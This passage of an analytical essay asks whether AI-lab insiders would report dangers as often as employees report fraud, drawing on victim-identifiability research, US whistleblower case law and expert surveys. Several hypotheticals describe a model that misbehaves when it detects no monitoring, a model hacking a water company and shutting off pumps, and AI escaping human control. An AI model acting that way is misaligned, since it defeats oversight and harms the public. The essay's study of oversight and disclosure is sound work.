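Taylor and Curtis (2007), in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms*, studied a situation closer to the researcher's. They gave audit seniors at an international accounting firm three short stories about superiors who broke professional rules. In one, a supervisor tells an auditor to sign off an unfinished procedure as complete. The violation has no obvious victim, and it is a lot like being told to pass a model that hasn't finished its safety tests.

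In Taylor and Curtis's study, auditors who saw the violations as more serious, and felt more responsible for acting, were more likely to say they would report them, persist, and support a colleague who reported. So people can feel they ought to report a skipped check without having a victim in mind. But Taylor and Curtis asked only about reports inside the firm, and they measured moral intensity as seriousness plus responsibility. That leaves out proximity and concentration, so we can't estimate from their result how many more auditors would have reported if someone had clearly been hurt.

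Most of this research measures what people say they would do. Of the 217 studies that Nicholls and colleagues reviewed, 117 asked participants to respond to a hypothetical scenario and only 30 asked about past events. Schmolke and Utikal note that the correlation between intending to blow the whistle and doing so seems to be rather low. They also describe a survey in which people predicted that they would report more than others would, which can't be true of everyone.

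### Does it help to know who the victim is?

Psychologists have tested identifiability more directly, though with donations rather than whistleblowing. Their term "identifiable victim effect" refers to the tendency to do more for a particular person than for an unknown one.

The identifiable victim effect is hard to isolate because a known victim usually differs from a statistical one in other ways. Jenni and Loewenstein considered four possible causes in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”* (1997). One is certainty. A child trapped in a well is definitely in trouble, while a safety barrier would protect people who each face only a small risk. We may care more about the child for that reason, and not because we know who she is.

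*Helping a victim or helping the victim* (Small and Loewenstein, 2003) reports a laboratory study in which some participants lost money and others could compensate them. People were more willing to compensate the losers when a draw had already determined who they were than when it was about to, even though they learned nothing personal about the losers in either case. A field study of charitable giving also found that people gave more when the beneficiary had already been chosen.

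This comparison matters for AI because the victims of a future accident are not yet determined. If the effect is real and carries over to reporting, the researcher would feel less urgency than someone who knew the victims were already determined, even if neither could name them.

*Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) reports the best-known experiments on identifiable victims. In one, participants who had received $5 for a survey could give some of it to a charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about millions of hungry people gave $1.14. Explaining this difference to people made them give less to the identified victim but did not make them give more to victims described by statistics.

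Later research found a much smaller effect than a doubling of donations. A doubling would be a serious problem for the optimist if it applied to whistleblowing. Lee and Feeley's 2016 meta-analysis found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between having an identified victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the 2007 work in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2024) and found no effect. They estimated that the share of variation explained by identifiability was 0.000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.003.

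The replication and the meta-analysis are compatible. The meta-analysis's correlation of 0.05 means that identifiability explains about 0.25 percent of the variation (0.05² = 0.0025), which lies just inside the replication's interval. So given the replication, an effect as large as the original study's is very unlikely, but one as small as the meta-analysis found is still possible.

For internal reports, we could ignore such a small effect. Suppose that half of all witnesses have a known victim in mind and half don't, and that 30 percent report overall. A correlation of 0.05 would then mean that about 32 percent of the first group report and 28 percent of the second.

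An identifiable victim could affect external disclosure more than the tiny effect in donation experiments suggests. If only 1 percent of witnesses overall tell an outsider, the same correlation would mean that about 1.5 percent do so when there is an identifiable victim and 0.5 percent when there isn't, a threefold difference. There is no good reason to expect the same correlation for donating to charity and for a rare and dangerous act like talking to a journalist. But the donation experiments don't show that victims hardly matter to whether the public hears a warning.

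The two decisions also differ in that a donor gives up a few dollars and directly helps somebody, while a whistleblower may give up a career and often can't undo the harm. Unlike a donor, she may also have to accuse a colleague, who is always identifiable. Sympathy for a known victim might help outweigh her sympathy for that colleague.

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, suggest that victims could also affect external disclosure through public opinion. Whistleblowers care whether the public will see them as heroes or snitches, and that may depend on how clearly the public can see the harm. They contrast Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked documents about the Vietnam War, with Edward Snowden, who revealed mass surveillance. Opinion is much more divided on Snowden, perhaps because the harm he revealed was more diffuse and harder to measure. A researcher who leaks a failed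 test may expect even less sympathy, since she can't yet show the public any harm.

### When an AI victim has a name

Some AI harms already have identifiable victims. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI after their 16-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with ChatGPT. We need to ask whether cases like this make insiders more likely to speak up.

Suppose an engineer's tests show that a chatbot encourages distressed users to hurt themselves in one of every million conversations. At 20 million conversations a day, that happens about 20 times daily. The engineer can be fairly sure that somebody will eventually act on one of these replies, but doesn't know who. Six months later, a newspaper reports that a particular man was injured after talking to the chatbot.

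The test result is the same as before, but the engineer's situation has changed. Managers can no longer call the harm hypothetical, though they may deny that the chatbot caused it. If the man sues, his lawyers could use the engineer's evidence to show what the company knew and when. The company may also want to fix the problem to protect its reputation, which makes an internal report more welcome. If more engineers spoke up after the newspaper story, we couldn't tell how much of the increase came from the victim having a name.

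A known victim also gives the public other ways to find out. The victim or his family can complain, as Raine's parents did when they sued. Similarly, customers and vendors supply about a third of the tips about occupational fraud. So a known victim might make each insider more willing to speak while reducing the share of dangers that insiders are the first to reveal. When an unreleased model has hurt nobody outside the company, no customer or parent can complain, and the public depends much more on insiders.

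Timing is another reason to count the two kinds of case separately. The engineer might have prevented the injury by disclosing the test result while the victim was still statistical. A disclosure after the newspaper story can help the man's lawsuit and protect other users, but it is weak evidence of how often insiders would warn of a danger before anyone gets hurt.

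## Speculative evidence and disagreement among experts

The critic's last two features are clear evidence and agreement about what it means. The accountant has both, but the researcher seems to have neither, because her model hasn't harmed anyone and her colleague thinks the test gives false alarms. People arguing about AI often treat these as one problem, but evidence is speculative when it bears on a harm that has not happened, and a matter is disputed when informed people judge the same evidence differently.

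Some dangers are speculative but undisputed. Suppose a developer's security team discovers that any of 3,000 employees could copy the company's best model onto a laptop and walk out with it. As far as anyone knows, nobody has. But everyone on the team, including the manager who doesn't want to pay for the fix, agrees that a spy could do it.

Other cases are disputed but not speculative, because the harm has already happened and the disagreement is about its cause. Suppose a hospital starts using an AI model to decide which emergency patients see a doctor first, and more of them die that winter than the winter before. After looking at the same records, some of the developer's staff conclude that the model ranks heart patients too low, while others blame a bad flu season.

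Disagreement among experts is probably a bigger obstacle to reporting than speculative evidence, since social consensus mattered more consistently than probability or immediacy in Kusyk and Schwartz's review. This evidence is indirect, because people can agree that using a dangerous model would be wrong and still disagree about whether a particular model is dangerous.

### How likely and how soon

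US law on federal employees treats speculative evidence differently from disagreement among experts. That law doesn't cover AI companies, but the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger", a phrase taken from that law. If the bill passed, judges would probably interpret the phrase using cases decided under the existing law.

The case of Teresa Chambers, the park police chief, took seven years to resolve. Her superiors put her on leave in December 2003, after The Washington Post quoted her saying that her force lacked money, and removed her the next July. In 2006 the Merit Systems Protection Board upheld her removal. It said that she had only expressed a policy disagreement on which reasonable minds might differ.

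The Federal Circuit, the court that reviews the board's decisions, sent the case back. In the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), the judges held that a policy disagreement can also reveal a danger, and that the board should have considered the danger separately. They gave several factors for deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific:

- **Likelihood.** The law should not protect a disclosure if harm could result only under speculative or improbable conditions.
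- **Timing.** Harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.
- **Nature of the harm.** The worse the potential consequences, the more substantial the danger.

The likelihood and timing of a harm help determine whether the danger is specific, and the nature of the harm helps determine whether it is substantial. An employee has to show that the danger is both specific and substantial, so a remote harm doesn't automatically qualify just because it would be terrible.

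The court also quoted two examples from a 1978 Senate report. Protection covers a nuclear engineer who says that a particular reactor's cooling system is inadequate, but not an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency isn't doing enough for the environment. This is similar to the difference between a specific disclosure about AI and a general warning.

In 2010 the court ruled that the law protected Chambers's remarks about the understaffed parkway. The U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board explained in its report that year that the outcome of the understaffing wasn't speculative because accidents had already happened. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2011), the board ordered the government to cancel her removal.

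The officials disagreed repeatedly, even about a danger as ordinary as traffic. One board member dissented in her favour in 2006, and one judge dissented against her in 2008. When the board ruled against her again in 2009, its two members disagreed on the reasons. The case gives an insider at an AI developer little help in predicting whether a judge will find the danger she reports specific enough, but it does show that she may have to wait a long time to find out.

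### The luggage scanner and the shotgun shells

Stanley Miller's job was rather like the researcher's. According to Courthouse News, he oversaw covert tests of American airport security, in which his team tried to get simulated bombs and bags tainted with explosive residue past screeners. When the Transportation Security Administration planned to change its procedures, Miller thought the changes would make it easier to get a bomb onto a plane. He told people outside his chain of command, and the agency proposed to suspend him for 14 days.

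An administrative judge ruled against the screener, partly because he had no education or training in explosives. The board reversed the ruling in 2009. Gilbert Employment Law's *Whistleblower Protection for Screener* explains that his four years of running the tests were enough to make his belief reasonable, and that he didn't have to prove it true. The agency presumably disagreed with him about the changes, since it wanted to make them, but he was still protected.

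Miller had disclosed that a machine for detecting explosives in luggage missed them 10 percent of the time. The board held that this was a substantial and specific danger because a bomb on an airliner would be catastrophic. It treated the government's extensive screening as a sign of how likely and imminent such an attack was.

Mogyorossy, a guard, reported that security staff had only six shotgun shells each. In 2004, the board gave the opposite answer in that case, calling the danger speculative.

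Both dangers depended on an attacker who might never come. But Miller had a failure rate for the scanner, while Mogyorossy had no figure for how often six shells would be too few. An airliner also carries far more people than a guard post protects. And the government had spent heavily on preventing exactly the attack Miller worried about, which helped his case. All three differences seem relevant, but a different board could easily have decided that an underarmed guard is as specific a danger as an unreliable scanner.

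The argument about the government's precautions could help AI insiders. A developer that publishes a safety framework and spends heavily on safeguards against a model evading its control will find it harder to call that danger far-fetched when an employee reports it. But the argument, like SB 53, also gives companies a reason to promise less.

Neither man's case ended well for him. After the board's ruling, Miller's case went back for another hearing. He appealed the result, and in *Miller v. Dept. of Homeland Security* (2010) the Federal Circuit upheld it without giving reasons. Mogyorossy had lost his job during his probationary period, for sleeping on duty among other things. According to FedSmith (2006), the appeals court found he hadn't proved that he made the disclosures he was by then claiming, which were about overtime pay and rest breaks. The two rulings help show what counts as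 a danger, but proving a danger is only one step towards keeping a job.

### When reasonable people disagree

The test that the board wrongly applied to Chambers came from the case of John White, who ran education programmes at an Air Force base in Nevada. In 1992 he told the Air Force that its new quality standards for colleges teaching on its bases were unsound and too burdensome, and it moved him to another job at the same pay.

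The board first sided with the whistleblower because many colleges and other education officers shared his view. The Federal Circuit rejected this reasoning in 1999, holding that agreement from colleagues isn't enough. A disinterested observer who knew what the employee knew must be able to reasonably conclude that the agency's actions were gross mismanagement. In *White v. Department of the Air Force* (2004), the court added that a lawful policy counts as gross mismanagement only if the agency's error is "not debatable among reasonable people".

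White couldn't meet that test. He knew of 22 letters of complaint from 13 institutions, but at least 50 institutions took part in the programme, and some of the 13 objected only to parts of it. The Air Force had abandoned the standards by 1996, but the court held that this didn't show they were a mistake beyond debate in 1992. A whistleblower can therefore turn out to be right without having been protected at the time.

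Under the court's ruling, an employee doesn't need unanimous support, and a policy isn't debatable just because somebody once approved it, since "not every policy-maker is necessarily a reasonable person". The court also refused the government's request to exclude all policy disputes from protection.

Most importantly for AI, this test covers only mismanagement. A footnote in the ruling exempts alleged violations of law; an employee can reasonably believe the law was broken even when that is debatable. Four years later, *Chambers* established that the test doesn't apply to dangers. If the bill in Congress became law, an AI developer couldn't defeat a claim about a dangerous model just by finding a reasonable expert who disagreed. It could still use that expert to argue, under the likelihood factor, that harm is unlikely.

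Congress has changed the law since these cases, but the distinction remains. The *Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012* excludes communications about lawful policy decisions, unless the employee reasonably believes the communications are evidence of a danger, gross mismanagement or another listed wrong. In *Stevens v. Merit System Protection Board*, a case under the amended law, the judges still used White's test for gross mismanagement.

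### Three disclosures from an AI developer

Imagine that three employees of a developer each make a disclosure, and that the federal standard for dangers applies to them.

The first reveals that during a test, a model got into a water company's computers and shut off the pumps for an hour. The developer told nobody. The second, the researcher, reveals that a model the company is about to use internally misbehaves when it detects no sign of monitoring. The third says that, given how fast the company is moving, its systems will probably escape human control within ten years, but he reveals nothing about any particular model.

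| | Concealed incident | Failed test | Forecast of loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| How likely is harm? | It has already happened once | Unknown | Experts disagree widely |
| How soon? | Soon, if the cause remains | Once the team starts using the model | Within ten years |
| How bad? | An interrupted water supply, perhaps worse next time | Anything from nothing to very serious | Possibly catastrophic |
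| Tied to a particular system? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would the standard protect it? | Probably | Uncertain | Probably not |

The concealed incident resembles the parkway case, where accidents had already happened and the shortage of officers continued. But if the developer has since fixed the fault, a court might say the danger is over. The employee would then need to show that hiding the incident broke a rule, a claim the law treats more generously.

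Like Miller, the researcher tests safeguards for a living and has a result about a system that people are about to rely on. But everyone agrees that a scanner has failed when it clears a bag containing explosives, whereas her colleague disputes whether her result shows a failure at all. Her case would be stronger if she could show, for example, that models that failed this test later misbehaved in real use.

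The third employee is like the official who complains that the government isn't protecting the environment. The board has refused to protect warnings of a "negligible, remote, or ill-defined peril" that involves no particular person, place or thing. The employee could strengthen his case by naming a particular model and a launch date, but that would be a different disclosure.

So the warning about the largest possible harm gets the least protection. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing ten million people means 10,000 expected deaths, while a 90 percent chance of killing ten people means nine. A judge who considers likelihood separately from severity could still protect only the warning about the ten.

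In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) considers what rules a government project to build human-level AI would need, and suggests loosening the standard so that an employee need only reasonably believe that disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. This might cover the third employee, but it might also cover almost any leak that slowed the project down, at least if the leaker had good reasons for thinking the project dangerous. A government would probably find that hard to accept.

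### Do witnesses wait for proof?

Most people deciding whether to tell their manager about something have never heard of John White, so the more direct question is whether weak evidence keeps them quiet.

In Miceli and Near's study of nearly 8,600 employees, people who had seen what they thought was wrongdoing were more likely to report it if they had convincing evidence. This supports the critic. But "convincing" here means convincing to the witness, who can be quite sure of evidence that half her colleagues reject. The employees also answered after they had decided whether to report, so those who had reported might have collected better evidence in the process or remembered their evidence as stronger than it was.

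Another of their results is better news for the optimist. If the organisation seemed to depend on the wrongdoing and threatened retaliation, those who reported were more likely to go to an outsider. An AI developer that needs its new model in order to stay ahead of its competitors may be in a similar position. (This concerns where whistleblowers go, not how many people become whistleblowers.)

Surveys like this one can also miss a large part of the effect, because they begin with people who already think they have seen wrongdoing. A witness to something ambiguous must first decide whether it is a danger, and only then whether to report it. If she decides it's a false alarm, the survey doesn't count her as a witness who stayed silent.

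Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 accountants see false invoices and 100 AI staff see a failed test. Ninety-five of the accountants conclude they are seeing fraud, and 40 percent of those report it, making 38 reports. Only 20 of the AI staff conclude that the model is dangerous. They are just as willing to report, so 40 percent do, making eight reports. A survey would show an observer reporting rate of 40 percent in both groups, even though the accountants made almost five times as many reports.

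This is a serious problem for applying fraud-reporting rates to AI. A rate could be right for insiders who believe they have seen a danger but far too high for all insiders who saw the evidence. To correct it, we would need to know what fraction of insiders who see evidence of danger recognise it as such, and we can't learn that from fraud surveys.

### How far apart the experts are

Experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the wording, the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, and between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers put the chance at 10 percent or more.

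In 2025, Severin Field published a smaller survey of 111 AI experts, which found two camps. One sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Even so, 78 percent of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Models have improved a lot since the first survey, and opinions may have changed too, but there is little sign of consensus. Anthropic has written that making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, as Hastings-Woodhouse notes. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" the same month, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

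This helps the critic less than it seems to, for two reasons. First, people can disagree about a probability and still agree about what to do. An engineer who thought a reactor had a 5 percent chance of melting down would report it, and so would one who put the chance at 50 percent. Second, the experts who give the median answer in Grace's survey don't think the danger is negligible.

These surveys cover the technology as a whole, while an insider's disclosure is usually about something much narrower. The researcher and her colleague might both think that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and still disagree about whether this test works. They might also disagree completely about the long run but both accept that a model broke into a water company's computers. Survey results are a reasonable guide to how much argument a general warning will meet, but they give very little indication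 of how many of the people who saw a particular test result believed it.

### How a dispute could keep her quiet

Suppose the researcher starts out 70 percent sure that the failed test reveals a real problem, and her colleague, who knows as much about it as she does, is only 20 percent sure. If she respects his judgement, she might meet him halfway, at 45 percent. Nobody has pressured her, and she may be reasoning well, but she now thinks it slightly more likely than not that there is no real problem, so she has less reason to take the risk of warning anyone.

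If an employee thinks there is a 45 percent chance of a serious problem, that is still enough reason to email her manager, who can order more tests. It may not be enough reason to call a journalist, since that could end her career, and a false alarm would also embarrass her and everyone who worries about AI. So we should expect disagreement among experts to suppress external disclosures more than internal reports.

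She may also expect that nobody will act. In the 1992 survey of federal employees, most of the witnesses who had stayed silent gave that as a reason, and disagreement among experts makes the expectation more plausible. An executive who wants to start using the model can read her report, ask the colleague for a second opinion, and sincerely conclude that the test gives false alarms. A company can also encourage doubts that suit it, as some did about older hazards.

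A regulator or journalist outside the company faces the same difficulty, though they wouldn't if the evidence were eleven false invoices. Neither can rerun the test on a model that only the developer has, and each may find two qualified people who interpret the result in opposite ways.

### How a dispute could free her

On the other hand, if everyone argues about safety all the time, one more argument is a small step. At a firm where nobody questions the accounts, an accountant who asks about a supplier has already made a small accusation. But a researcher can say at lunch that she thinks the new model is unsafe if her company's leaders publicly discuss whether their product might be catastrophic. By the time she writes to an executive, she may have said it twenty times and found out who agrees with her.

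She may well find allies. People who take jobs testing AI for dangerous behaviour are likely to think it is possible, so a safety team can be fairly united even when the wider field is split. White's allies were not enough in court, but having a colleague who sees the same problem probably matters a lot to someone trying to decide whether she is imagining it.

This freedom may be limited. A culture of open argument makes it easy to express an opinion, but it doesn't lift the confidentiality agreement that covers the test results. It may even make external disclosure seem unnecessary, since a researcher who can speak freely inside the company may feel she has done her part. The public may also not notice one more general warning when company leaders are already warning of catastrophe.

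Disagreement can also help for reasons unrelated to culture. If shared disbelief silences a whole team, a divided team is better than one that agrees on the wrong answer. In a hypothetical example, two developers each have 200 insiders who know about every danger. On average, 10 percent of the insiders at each company believe the evidence. Each of them has a 2 percent chance of telling an outsider, and the rest say nothing.

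At the first company, everybody always agrees. All 200 believe the evidence in one case out of ten, and in the other nine nobody does. The chance that an outsider hears about a given danger is:

0.1 × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.10

At the second company, people always disagree, and 20 of the 200 believe the evidence in every case. The chance is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The second company's dangers are more than three times as likely to come out, though its staff are no braver and no more worried on average. When most people doubt a danger, lasting disagreement makes disclosure more likely than consensus does. But if nearly everyone would otherwise have believed the evidence, disagreement can only reduce the number of people willing to speak. The example also assumes that the 20 believers stay confident despite being outnumbered nine to one, and some of them surely wouldn't.

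So the critic is probably right that insiders warn less often about a danger experts dispute than about an obvious one, like the false invoices. But they may warn about a disputed danger at least as often as about one the whole company has decided to dismiss.

### Accountants disagree too

The contrast also depends on choosing false invoices as the typical fraud. Suppose customers owe a company $100 million, and its accountants have to estimate how much of it will never be paid. The finance director says 2 percent. An accountant who has watched several customers go bankrupt thinks 8 percent is realistic. If she is right, the director's estimate overstates profits by $6 million. But the losses lie in the future and another accountant might side with the director, so her evidence is speculative and disputed, like the researcher's.

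Now suppose the accountant finds an email in which the director writes, "Make it 2 percent or we miss our target." She still can't prove that 8 percent is the right number, but she no longer has to, because the email shows that the director chose 2 percent to meet the target rather than because he believed it. In this kind of fraud, the clear evidence is often about how someone reached a judgement rather than whether it was correct.

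Only a small share of the ACFE's cases involved false financial statements, so its data probably contain few arguments about estimates. But the rough figure of one in 20 securities frauds exposed by employees comes from large companies that deceived their investors, where such judgements are common. Some employees in those cases must have wondered whether they were looking at fraud or optimism, and their doubts have already lowered the figure. A forecaster who starts from one in 20 and then subtracts a lot because AI evidence is ambiguous would be counting part of the ambiguity twice.

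When Dyck, Morse and Zingales filtered out frivolous suits, they probably also removed many cases where the accounts were merely debatable. The remaining frauds were likely clearer than a typical dispute about an AI model.

Some danger signals at AI developers are as concrete as the evidence in a fraud case. If a model breaks into another organisation's computers, as models from several developers did in 2026, the logs record what it did and when. A report might list a test as complete although nobody ran it, or an executive might refuse in writing to pay for monitoring. Even an expert who thinks theories about AI escaping human control are nonsense could confirm each of these.

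Disputed cases often include plain records too. Suppose the researcher's manager had promised to repeat the test before anyone used the model, then cancelled the repeat because the team was behind schedule. The researcher and her colleague may never agree on whether the first result was a false alarm, but they can both see that nobody ran the second test. If she reports the cancellation without making claims about the model's intentions, her evidence is much closer to the accountant's, and her colleague might even sign the email.

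## Differences that could make AI warnings more common

The critic lists only features that make an AI danger harder to report than a fraud. But AI developers also differ from ordinary firms in ways that could make their staff speak up more. At least five such differences seem plausible. Some mostly encourage general warnings, which fraud statistics don't count, and others encourage specific disclosures.

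### Looking for danger as a job

Frontier AI developers pay safety researchers and red-teamers to find out what can go wrong with their models. People are also paid to look for fraud, and in the ACFE's data they find slightly more frauds than employee tips reveal. A developer with a large safety team should therefore notice more signs of danger and produce more internal reports. Its testers can also give a journalist a specific result, a date and the name of a model, whereas an engineer with a bad feeling about the company can offer only an opinion.

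Reports made as part of someone's job, which lawyers call "duty speech", have less secure legal protection. Ganz and Koch want laws to protect duty speech without holding it to a higher standard than other reports. They add that some of the people best placed to find problems are volunteers, whom existing laws often don't cover.

According to a 2011 report by the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board, the Federal Circuit held in 2001 that a federal employee who tells a wrongdoer about the wrongdoer's own misconduct hasn't made a "disclosure", because a disclosure has to reveal something hidden. Congress has since reversed that rule, but only for federal staff. California's SB 53 is more favorable to safety researchers, who are the main group it protects for reporting dangers that break no law.

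Safety researchers also talk to outside experts, and it can be hard to distinguish these conversations from leaks. In 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers over their contact with a researcher at an outside safety group. OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it hadn't fired them for raising safety concerns, but the three said that they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company (Constantin, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, 2026). The researchers wrote in an open letter that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been "an integral part of working at OpenAI" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026).

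Some insiders may find it easier to speak because an outside reviewer will ask them questions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) discusses reviews that check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic had already committed to commissioning them. Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, though they may also censor themselves. These conversations could produce specific disclosures with no good equivalent in fraud statistics, but the public might never hear about them because the reviewer would normally report to the company.

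### Lives at stake

Most of the frauds in the statistics cost somebody money, while many people who worry about AI think it could kill people. In its 2010 survey, the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board again asked how important various factors would be "in encouraging you to report an illegal or wasteful activity".

| Consideration | Share who called it "very important" |
|---|---|
| The activity might endanger people's lives | 91.2% |
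| It had serious costs to the government | 60.0% |
| They would be protected from reprisal | 59.3% |
| Something would be done to correct it | 57.4% |
| The people they told would keep their identity confidential | 52.6% |
| It was a serious ethical violation, though it cost little | 48.5% |
| The wrongdoers would be punished | 38.3% |
| Management would recognise them for a good deed | 16.8% |
| They could receive a cash award | 6.7% |

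The board concluded that saving lives mattered more to people than punishment or reward. (The chart's figure of only 62 percent calling protection from reprisal important at all looks like a misprint, because the answers to that question add up to just 77 percent.) Past behaviour gives some support to these stated motives, since witnesses in the 1992 survey had reported dangers to public health or safety unusually often.

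Still, the 91 percent figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because hardly anyone wants to say in a government survey that other people's lives are unimportant. The question was also about illegal or wasteful activity, so the answers don't show what people would do about a lawful danger. And a federal employee who imagines endangered lives is probably thinking of something like a cracked dam, where deaths are likely and could come soon.

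Answers to another survey question suggest that this matters. The board asked what would affect people's decision whether to report wrongdoing, including a health or safety danger, if they saw it tomorrow. Seventy-four percent said that having sufficient proof would matter to some or a great extent, and 58 percent said the same about the worry that the wrongdoing might not be serious enough. The researcher with the failed test could agree that lives matter more than anything else and still wait, because she can't show that any are in danger.

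Her colleague may be thinking about lives too. If he believes better models will soon help cure cancer, he will think a delay caused by a false alarm could kill people, whereas there is no such argument for not reporting false invoices.

High stakes probably encourage both general warnings and specific disclosures, but general warnings more. Someone who fears a catastrophe in five years can write an essay about it without connecting it to any one test. A specific disclosure can itself be dangerous. If an insider discovers an easy way to make a model help with a cyberattack, an attacker would want the same details that would convince a journalist, so caring more about lives may make her more reluctant to publish them.

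### No crime to confess

A bookkeeper who entered the eleven false invoices because her boss told her to can't report them without admitting her own part. Complicity doesn't stop everyone, since 20 to 33 percent of the known whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied were complicit. But we don't know how many people it did stop.

A researcher who criticises a lawful decision to use a model doesn't have to confess to a crime, even if she helped to build the model, or accuse a colleague of one. Not having to accuse a colleague should make her more willing to speak, since 33 percent of respondents in the board's 2010 survey said that concern about getting someone in trouble would affect, at least to some extent, their decision whether to report.

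People can feel guilty about lawful things, though. If an insider has spent three years training these models, calling them too dangerous to use means criticizing her own work, and her friends on the team may take it as a judgement on theirs. *Launching Third Opinion*, which announced an advice service for AI insiders, drew on conversations with over 50 people in the field. According to the announcement, many insiders don't want to harm their own lab, and want to know whether a concern is well founded before they do anything. An insider can escape that uncertainty by no longer feeling responsible, and then she can stay silent without ever having to decide to.

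The advantage also disappears if she breaks her contract by revealing a test result. This difference should therefore make general warnings and internal reports more common but have little effect on specific disclosures.

### When executives are worried too

AI executives say publicly that their products could be catastrophic, whereas finance directors don't say publicly that their accounts might be fraudulent. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

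Employees can join a public warning at little risk. In July 2026, a thousand workers from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a public letter asking the US government for regulation (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). Vice presidents at Meta and Google supported it (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026). A company would find it awkward to punish someone for signing a letter that vice presidents supported, and even more awkward to punish a thousand people for it.

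Asking for regulation doesn't require anyone to reveal what happened in a particular test, so it would be a mistake to count a thousand people who ask for it as whistleblowers.

This public worry could even discourage some insiders from warning. In the 2010 federal survey, 34 percent said that believing someone else had already reported the wrongdoing would affect their decision. An AI insider might feel the same after hearing her chief executive warn about the technology on television, even if he didn't mention a specific failed test that she knows about. The public may also be tired of such warnings. Newton (2026), in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, calls the labs "lousy messengers" on AI safety but adds that it would be foolish to ignore them. If people think an executive's warning is partly an advertisement for his product's power, an employee who repeats it will have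 trouble convincing them that hers is not. A specific disclosure should have less of this problem because it includes information the executive left out.

Openness about AI in general also doesn't guarantee openness about the company. Staff at Google DeepMind have petitioned for the removal of a contract clause that forbids them to criticise their employer, even after they leave. According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which draws on reporting by The Washington Post, Google said that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against former staff. It has started removing the clause from new contracts but hasn't changed the old ones. One employee suspected that the point of an unenforceable clause was to intimidate people. A clause like this threatens general warnings in particular,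 since it can cover opinions that contain no secrets.

### Lawyers, money and a second opinion

Several organisations now help AI insiders decide whether to speak and pay some of the costs if they do. AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets someone who works on frontier AI anonymously ask independent experts a question. AIWI helps word the question so that it contains no confidential information and doesn't identify the company, then recruits suitable experts and passes on their answers.

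The researcher could ask how often tests like hers give false alarms. A good answer might settle the argument with her colleague, or at least help her judge whether she is being unreasonable. But the experts can't see her result, so they can't tell her whether this alarm is false. In AIWI's example, gathering the answers takes three weeks, and her team may already be using the model by then.

For people who want to go further, AIWI lists funds that offer free legal advice and grants, and decide case by case whom to help. LASST, which a commercial litigator founded in 2024, runs one of these funds. It can help current and former employees, contractors, and supporters such as relatives or journalists, according to AIWI's *LASST*. However, Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund* marked the fund as inactive in April 2026. That may be an error in the directory, but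 a nervous insider who saw it might not ask for help.

The available figures on use suggest growing demand:

- Psst, a non-profit that gives technology workers legal advice, received roughly 100 requests for support in its first year. These included submissions from 55 employees to an encrypted safe, its co-founder told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists.
- The Signals Network's *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots* says that the number of people who contacted the organisation rose 268 percent in 2025, while the number of whistleblowers it supported almost doubled. The share of those people it could help must have fallen by roughly half.
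- AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026, 16 of them about AI safety. By AIWI's count, one year of anonymous disclosures outnumbered the named cases it had documented from almost a decade.

None of these is a reporting rate. Psst and The Signals Network don't deal only with AI developers (one of Psst's users was a former head of security at WhatsApp), and someone who asks for advice may decide to say nothing. Some people found The Signals Network because ChatGPT recommended it, so part of the increase may come from better publicity. We also can't tell how many of the anonymous sources would have spoken without help.

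These services are also small compared with what an insider can lose. Psst had five employees when Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* described it. A grant can pay a lawyer, but it won't replace a visa or a large equity stake. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in 2024 one OpenAI researcher risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. He couldn't have known when he refused that OpenAI would back down after press coverage.

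Psst's most promising idea may be to connect workers with similar concerns. A witness who thinks she is the only one on her team with doubts could learn that two others share them. That might break the kind of shared silence that makes a large team no more likely to speak up than a small one.

Support like this should mainly increase specific disclosures, because most people can publish an opinion without such help, but someone with secret test results badly needs a lawyer. The lawyer may well advise her to take the results to a regulator instead of a newspaper, so the public won't necessarily hear more even if disclosures increase.

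### Who is there to see the danger

All five differences could make warnings more common only if someone who worries about AI is present when the danger signal appears. But people choose where to work, and those who worry about AI might avoid frontier developers, join them to make the technology safer, or join and later leave.

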